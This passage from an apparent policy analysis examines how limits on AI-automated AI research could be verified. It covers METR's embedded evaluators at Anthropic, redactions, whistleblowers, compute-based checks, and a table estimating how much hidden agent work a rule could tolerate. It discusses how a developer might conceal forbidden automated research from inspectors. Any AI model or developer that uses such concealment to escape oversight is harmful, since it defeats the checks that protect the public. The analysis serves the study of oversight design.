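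This was enough for METR to estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed, and to contradict the company's public account. METR was measuring the speed of progress, which doesn't require an account of every agent's work. It was not checking compliance, because no limit applied to Anthropic's research at the time.

Anthropic could redact evidence but not METR's overall conclusions about risk. METR could also say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the missing material mattered. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid, but METR included a table of important evidence it could or could not discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing.

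Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where noted, none of the information redacted from the report was important to METR's conclusions. The difference is probably mostly due to the subject. A company can describe how it monitors its agents without helping its rivals much, but explaining why its research has sped up would help them considerably. A rule based on the speed of research would depend on the evidence that companies most want to keep secret.

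Under a separate arrangement, Anthropic has embedded six evaluators from METR. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

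METR is the only evaluator with this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report but still needs permission to publish. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter a great deal for a limit on automated research, because a new architecture designed by agents would be among the clearest signs that the limit had failed.

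Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but banks, unlike the developers, don't get to choose their examiners. Experts quoted by NDTV worry about independence for this reason, and thezvi thinks the developers have fallen short of their promise of employee-like access because they have trade secrets to protect. Their fear of leaks is reasonable. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Attackers would have far more reason to target an inspectorate that held every frontier developer's secrets.

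Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, claims that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. Anthropic's 14-day wait would be an easy first test. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said whether anyone will check the wait or log which jobs used the new model. METR's embedded team seems well placed to check, if Anthropic asks it to and gives it the logs.

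### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that no log contains, such as a project that managers ran on separate machines or deliberately labelled as safety work. This makes a large project risky to hide. If 200 people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is below 10%. Automation makes breaches more serious and also weakens this source of evidence, because a company that has handed most of its research to agents needs fewer people to know about a breach.

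Legal protection for whistleblowers is patchy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the public or a violation of that law. An engineer who noticed only that colleagues had used a new model three days too early might not qualify. A national limit would need its own protection for anyone who reports a breach, and ideally a way for them to show inspectors the evidence without publishing it. Whistleblowers also tend to come forward late, and a single employee may misread an innocent project, so their reports are most useful for deciding where to inspect.

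### Which rules are easiest to check

A compute limit is the easiest to check. An inspector who knows the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can calculate an upper bound on the size of a training run. Developers might divide a run between sites or present it as several smaller ones, but they would still have to account for the chips. However, a developer could comply fully with a compute limit and still do any amount of automated research in small experiments.

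A waiting period for a named model is a reasonable compromise. The inspector has to watch only one model for a few weeks, and the company's servers can log every request to it. But the inspector would need the models' real names, the dates on which their training ended, and some way to confirm that the list was complete. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic gave METR codenames for its unreleased models, and that METR understood the company used different ones internally.

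An inspector could check annawang's version more easily than Anthropic's, because annawang's would prohibit even ordinary coding jobs. Under either version, researchers could read what the new model wrote for a permitted purpose and use its ideas in other work.

Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run is even harder to confirm, because nobody outside the company saw the original date. Tech Trenches makes this complaint but also notes that Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can therefore provide a little assurance without inspection, but only about statements a company chooses to make.

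How hard it is to check a full ban depends on what it covers. To enforce a ban on AI systems improving AI, an inspector would have to show that none of a developer's many agents was doing forbidden work, which means distinguishing coding help from automated research in each case, a difficult task. A ban on full RSI looks easier to check because the developer would have to show that people are still involved, but human approvals are easy to produce and may be weak evidence of involvement. The broadest ban, on all frontier development, is in some ways the simplest to check, since any large training run would be a breach and inspectors would not need to establish who had written the code. However, it would also stop a great deal of legitimate research.

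An acceleration threshold is the hardest to check. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Days earlier, Anthropic had told investors that it might cross the threshold soon. Anthropic was less confident in its own August estimate because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement, Benzinga (2026) reports.

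Better access alone might not settle such disagreements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that when METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it had answers to more than two dozen questions and text omitted from the public version. METR (2026) still concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it had too few participants and badly framed questions. Measuring a change in speed also takes time. Anthropic finished three new models between July and October, a period about as long as METR's assessment, so a company could be well past a threshold before an inspector was confident the company had reached it.

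### Missile silos and data centres

Anthropic has warned that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. The usual reply is that frontier computing is concentrated in a few places. Scher and colleagues argue that checking is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 7 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment, which is roughly as much as ten thousand American homes use. A site of that size needs a power supply, cooling plant and many suppliers, so an intelligence agency has a good chance of finding it. The largest developers have far more chips than this.

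The concentration of computing helps inspectors find secret data centres, but it helps much less with detecting secret work in a known one. A missile silo has only one use, so finding it is most of the work of verification, whereas a data centre can switch from serving hospitals to training a forbidden model within a day without any visible change. Inspectors at the site might catch the training, but they would struggle to tell research agents from the ordinary inference around them. Concentrated computing therefore makes a compute limit fairly easy to enforce between states but helps only a little with a limit on automated research.

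Better tools could change this. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open statement by employees of frontier companies published in July 2026, called for government support to develop them. Governments could build these tools before agreeing on any limit, and someone who opposes a slowdown today could still support having the option. Some of the signatories would have to build the tools or work alongside the inspectors, so their support makes it more plausible that companies would cooperate, though the number of signatories doesn't show whether the tools would work.

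### How much secret work a rule could survive

No inspection system will find everything, so it matters how much a cheater gains from the work it can hide. The growth model gives a rough estimate. With λ = 0.6, an uplift of 1.7 corresponds to about 2.4 times the research effort that people supply alone. Suppose a rule forbids all AI help with research, but some fraction of the agents' work continues in secret.

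The table's third column shows how long a cheating developer would need to catch up with a law-abiding leader whose initial lead equals four months of progress at the assisted pace. The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that every developer cheats equally and that a danger would arrive in three years if AI help remained legal.

| Share of agent work that continues | Research speed (no AI help = 1) | Time to close a four-month lead | Delay to the danger |
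|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Never | 25 months |
| 10% | 1.08 | Almost 7 years | 21 months |
| 25% | 1.20 | 34 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 1.38 | 18 months | 8 months |
| All | 1.70 | Just under 10 months | None |

At today's uplift from automation, a rule could miss a tenth of the forbidden work and still achieve most of its purpose. If it missed a quarter, a leading developer would still have almost three years to notice that its rival was catching up. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a cheater would hide its most valuable projects first and drop the rest.

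The share of agents' work that could be hidden without undermining a limit shrinks quickly as the models improve. Today, a developer would have to hide about a third of its agents' work to raise the pace of research by about 25%. If AI came to make research ten times as fast, hiding 1% would be enough to do that, and hiding 10% would make research 2.8 times as fast. If a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, as MIRI believes, a rule that slows most developers might fail completely because it missed one of them.

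How soon inspectors catch a breach matters as much as how much hidden work they miss. A developer that secretly kept a quarter of its agents working at today's uplift would gain about five weeks of unaided progress in six months. If the uplift were ten, hiding only a tenth of the agents' work would gain it almost eleven months of unaided progress in the same period.
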